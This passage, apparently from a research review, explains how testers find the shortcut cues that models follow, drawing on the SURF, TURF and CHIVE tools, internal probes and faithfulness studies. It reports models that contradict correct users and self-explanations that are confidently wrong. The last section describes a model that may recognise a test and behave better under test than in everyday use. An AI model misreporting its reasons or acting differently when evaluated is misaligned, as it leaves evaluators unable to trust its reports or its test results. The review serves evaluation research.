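| Rule | Flags a flushed face | Flags a pale face | With a blank display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face only | At any reading | Never | Follows the face |
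| Thermometer only | From 38.3 °C | From 38.3 °C | Ignores the face |
| Weighted sum | Above 37.8 °C | Above 38.8 °C | Follows the face |
| Thermometer, with the face as fallback | From 38.3 °C | From 38.3 °C | Follows the face |

The weighted model's switching points are one degree apart, so a flush counts for as much as an extra degree on the thermometer. Conflict cases at 37.0 °C and 39.5 °C would not have revealed this, because the model gets both right. The temperature sweep can't distinguish the thermometer rule from the fallback rule, because the two differ only when the display is blank.

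How a tester removes a cue can change the result. *The Model Says Walk* replaced either the distance or the purpose of the trip in the car-wash question. For Qwen3-8B, changing the distance had 7.6 times as much effect as changing the purpose when the replacements were vague phrases, and 38 times as much when they contradicted the original, for example by putting the car wash 100 kilometers away. These ratios are rough guides at best, so a tester should try several replacements.

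Detecting a rare training outcome requires many training runs. If one run in ten learns the coarse cue, testing a single run will miss that outcome 90% of the time. Finding at least one such run with 90% probability takes 22 runs, which is practical for a small classifier but not for a frontier language model.

The last step is to predict the error rate from the switching points and the makeup of the population. The weighted model will fail on flushed people with readings between 37.8 °C and 38.3 °C, and on pale people with readings from 38.3 °C to 38.8 °C. At the gym, the first group has 200 members and the second has none, so the predicted error is 20%. These counts have to come from a representative sample of the new setting, because constructed items don't show how common each group is.

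### Searching for cues that nobody listed

The procedure starts from a list of cues that may be incomplete. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) built two tools to find unexpected cues in language models. They argue that developers assemble post-training data from separate collections, each meant to teach one behavior, and that accidental features of a collection can become triggers for that behavior. For instance, when asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect and that the right answer was 5 + 8 = 13.

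The first tool, SURF, searches for prompts that trigger a behavior in the wrong context. The tester describes the behavior, such as contradicting a user who is right. A language model writes about 360 prompts, each combining up to five features from a long list, such as "asks for a yes-or-no answer" or "uses formal vocabulary". Another model scores how badly each response fails, from 0 to 100. SURF gives each feature a weight equal to the total score of the highest-scoring prompts that contain it, and uses these weights to choose features for the next round. A feature found in prompts that scored 90 and 80 gets a weight of 170, so SURF chooses it about 2.4 times as often as one found in a single prompt that scored 70.

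SURF returned 75 prompts for each model and behavior. Unwarranted contradiction occurred for 9% of these prompts in Claude Opus 4.5, 23% in GPT-5.1, 52% in Haiku 4.5 and 85% in Tülu 3, an open model. These rates don't estimate how often users see the problem, because SURF searches for the worst cases. But the failures recurred when Murray and colleagues reworded the prompts 20 times and sampled 100 responses to each version, with failure rates for most behaviors still in the tens of percent.

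The second tool, TURF, looks for the cause in the training data, which Tülu 3's developers have published. It finds the 1,000 training responses most similar to the failed one and counts the features their prompts share. When Tülu 3 wrote unrequested computer code in reply to formally worded questions, 831 of the 1,000 responses had formal, elaborate prompts. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85% of these uses come from one collection of coding tasks. Formal wording therefore predicted code fairly well in training, though it has little to do with whether a user wants code.

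Matching examples show only a correlation, so Murray and colleagues also changed the training data. Tülu 3 had learned from about 250 examples to reject false claims about inventions, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. It also rejected the true claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Retraining with fewer of these examples, or with added examples of true claims, made the model reject fewer true claims. It still rejected more than 90% of false ones, so it had become better at telling true claims from false ones rather than just more agreeable.

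Unexpected cues can also distort benchmark scores. Murray and colleagues rewrote 1,500 reasoning questions in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction training exercises, which ask for short answers. Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter on average, and its accuracy fell by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which didn't have this training, did about as well on the rewritten questions as on the originals, which suggests that the rewriting didn't simply make them harder.

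SURF combines features from a fixed list, and it finds only failures that someone can describe and that the grading model recognizes. TURF needs the training data, so it can't explain failures in closed models. Murray and colleagues traced behavior only to the supervised part of post-training, although later reinforcement learning can strengthen or weaken what a model learned there.

In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) use a system called CHIVE to look for failures that no one has described in advance. CHIVE takes many prompts, mostly from real user conversations, and collects 30 responses to each. An AI investigator looks for unexpected behavior in the responses, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behavior still occurs.

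In one investigation, a user wanted an explanation of a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 up to one less than its first parameter, then adds the second. With parameters of 10 and 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma 3 27B gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made this mistake in only one of 30. The original names were a coarse cue that usually describes a range correctly, while the arithmetic was the precise cue. Few testers would have listed parameter names as a cue in advance.

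### Forecasting behavior from a model's internals

A tester who can't construct the right conflict cases might still find signs of a model's rule in its internal activity. Li and colleagues tested this on their 270 small transformers, which could judge parentheses by counting or by nesting. They tried to predict which rule each model would follow on conflict cases by examining it only on ordinary strings, where both rules give the same answer.

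Researchers looked for attention heads that separate positions where closing parentheses outnumber opening ones from the rest. In the string `())(`, this happens at the third character, which shows that the nesting is wrong even though the totals match. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on conflict cases, but only 68% of the models that mostly followed the rule had such a head. Finding the head was therefore good evidence that a model mostly followed the nesting rule, while its absence was much weaker evidence that the model did not.

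Li and colleagues then made predictions for models they had set aside. When they compared a model that followed the nesting rule with one that didn't, predictions based on the heads ranked the pair correctly 85% of the time. Predictions based only on the training settings, such as the number of layers, did better, at 95%. But for settings that were missing from the earlier models, predictions based on the settings were correct 54% of the time, close to chance, compared with 73% for those based on the heads.

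An attention head associated with a rule doesn't necessarily carry it out. When the researchers made all the attention heads attend evenly to every position, models with one type of nesting head followed the nesting rule less, but models with another type followed it more. The same intervention lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on ordinary strings and conflict cases had a correlation of 0.24. A component that can be removed without affecting an ordinary test may therefore still matter after a distribution shift.

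This method needs many models whose behavior on conflict cases is already known, and for a large language model there may be only one. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether tools that describe an individual model's activity could help. AI agents each read a conversation and estimated whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the model's behavior. Some agents could also use one of three such tools, but none of the tools improved the predictions for either of the two models studied.

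The tools' descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior. But when the researchers checked one tool's output for edits that did change the behavior, only 0.6% of cases described the feature as the cause. The result doesn't apply to patching, which the researchers excluded because changing a model's internal state comes close to running the experiment itself. It also doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, who predicted which of two known rules a model would follow, not what caused a particular answer.

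### Asking a model which cue mattered

The simplest method is to ask the model which cue it used. Its explanation may be wrong, so the tester has to check it by changing the cue. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it mentions a factor in the prompt when changing that factor changes the decision, and omits the factor when the decision stays the same. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a broader test, in which a faithful explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions.

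The two definitions can conflict. Suppose the weighted fever model flags a flushed patient with a reading of 39.5 °C, and its explanation mentions both the reading and the face. Making the face pale doesn't change the decision, so mentioning the face is unfaithful under the first definition. It is faithful under the second, because it would help an observer predict that the model will miss a pale patient with a reading of 38.5 °C.

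Removing cues one at a time can also be misleading when the cues agree. The model would still flag this patient if the tester covered only the face or blanked only the display, so neither cue would seem to matter, even though the decision depends on them. The tester can avoid this mistake by removing both cues at once or making them conflict.

Karvonen and colleagues used the results of CHIVE's experiments to train models to predict whether an edit would change their own behavior. On new CHIVE cases, the trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the same conversations. The training also helped in a setting it hadn't covered. In that setting, a prompt contained a hint, such as a professor's supposed answer, and the model had to say whether removing the hint would change its own answer.

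Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B predicted each other's behavior as well as their own when they had been trained on the same data, so they don't seem to have used any special access to their own workings. A model's account of its reasons is therefore best treated as a hypothesis, much like an informed outsider's guess. Training models to write free-form explanations worked less well, because some of the explanations were confident, specific and wrong.

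Researchers can also bias such checks by looking only at questions the model answered correctly. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, studied tests that edit a step in a model's written reasoning and check whether the final answer changes as it should. Let A be 1 if it does and 0 otherwise, and let C be 1 if the original answer was correct and 0 otherwise. Keeping only the correct answers changes the measured faithfulness by

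Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1),

the covariance of A and C divided by the share of correct answers. Suppose 80% of answers are correct, and the edit has the right effect on 90% of those but only 50% of the others. The true rate is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 82%, but a researcher who drops the wrong answers would report 90%.

In Pan and Pan's main experiment, which tested the model GLM-5.3 on arithmetic problems, the difference was 7.4 percentage points. Differences in the number of editable steps, a rough measure of difficulty, accounted for 43% of it, and the rest remains unexplained. Pan and Pan recommend including every answer whenever the correct result after the edit is known. This matters for detecting coarse cues, because a model that copies the same cue both times can be right before the edit and wrong after it.

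### Unnatural questions and models that recognize a test

A model may fail a constructed question because the wording sounds odd. In CORE-100, raters gave the original questions an average of about 4 out of 5 for naturalness, and the versions without the requirement between 3.3 and 3.6. The awkward wording might explain some of the models' errors on the versions without the requirement, but probably not all of them, since the raters read the same sentences and chose the wrong action less often than any of the ten models. This comparison favors the raters, though, because their agreement determined which questions stayed in the test.

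Starting from real prompts reduces the problem. CHIVE's edits, such as renaming two parameters in a user's script, leave nearly all of the original text in place. They also show how a cue works in a real situation, whereas a constructed question may combine cues in ways users never would. However, real prompts may contain few conflicts of the kind the tester wants to study.

A model may also do well because it recognizes the test. Claude Fable 5's answer to Opper AI included the phrase "classic trick question" to describe the car-wash question. The model may have learned the question from the many discussions online, or it may have recognized it as a puzzle. Paired questions help detect the first case, because a model that has memorized "drive" will also give that answer when the purpose of the trip is to buy a gift card.

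Comparing two versions of a prompt helps less when the model may recognize the test. A model that reasons more carefully whenever a prompt looks like a puzzle could answer both versions correctly and still follow the coarse cue in everyday work. A tester can make this less likely by placing the conflict between cues inside a longer, ordinary task, where it stands out less. If the model does worse there, recognition is only one possible reason. Claude Sonnet 4.6's results show that a longer prompt can also weaken instructions that work well on their own. Either way, the result from the longer task is the better guide to how the model will behave in use.
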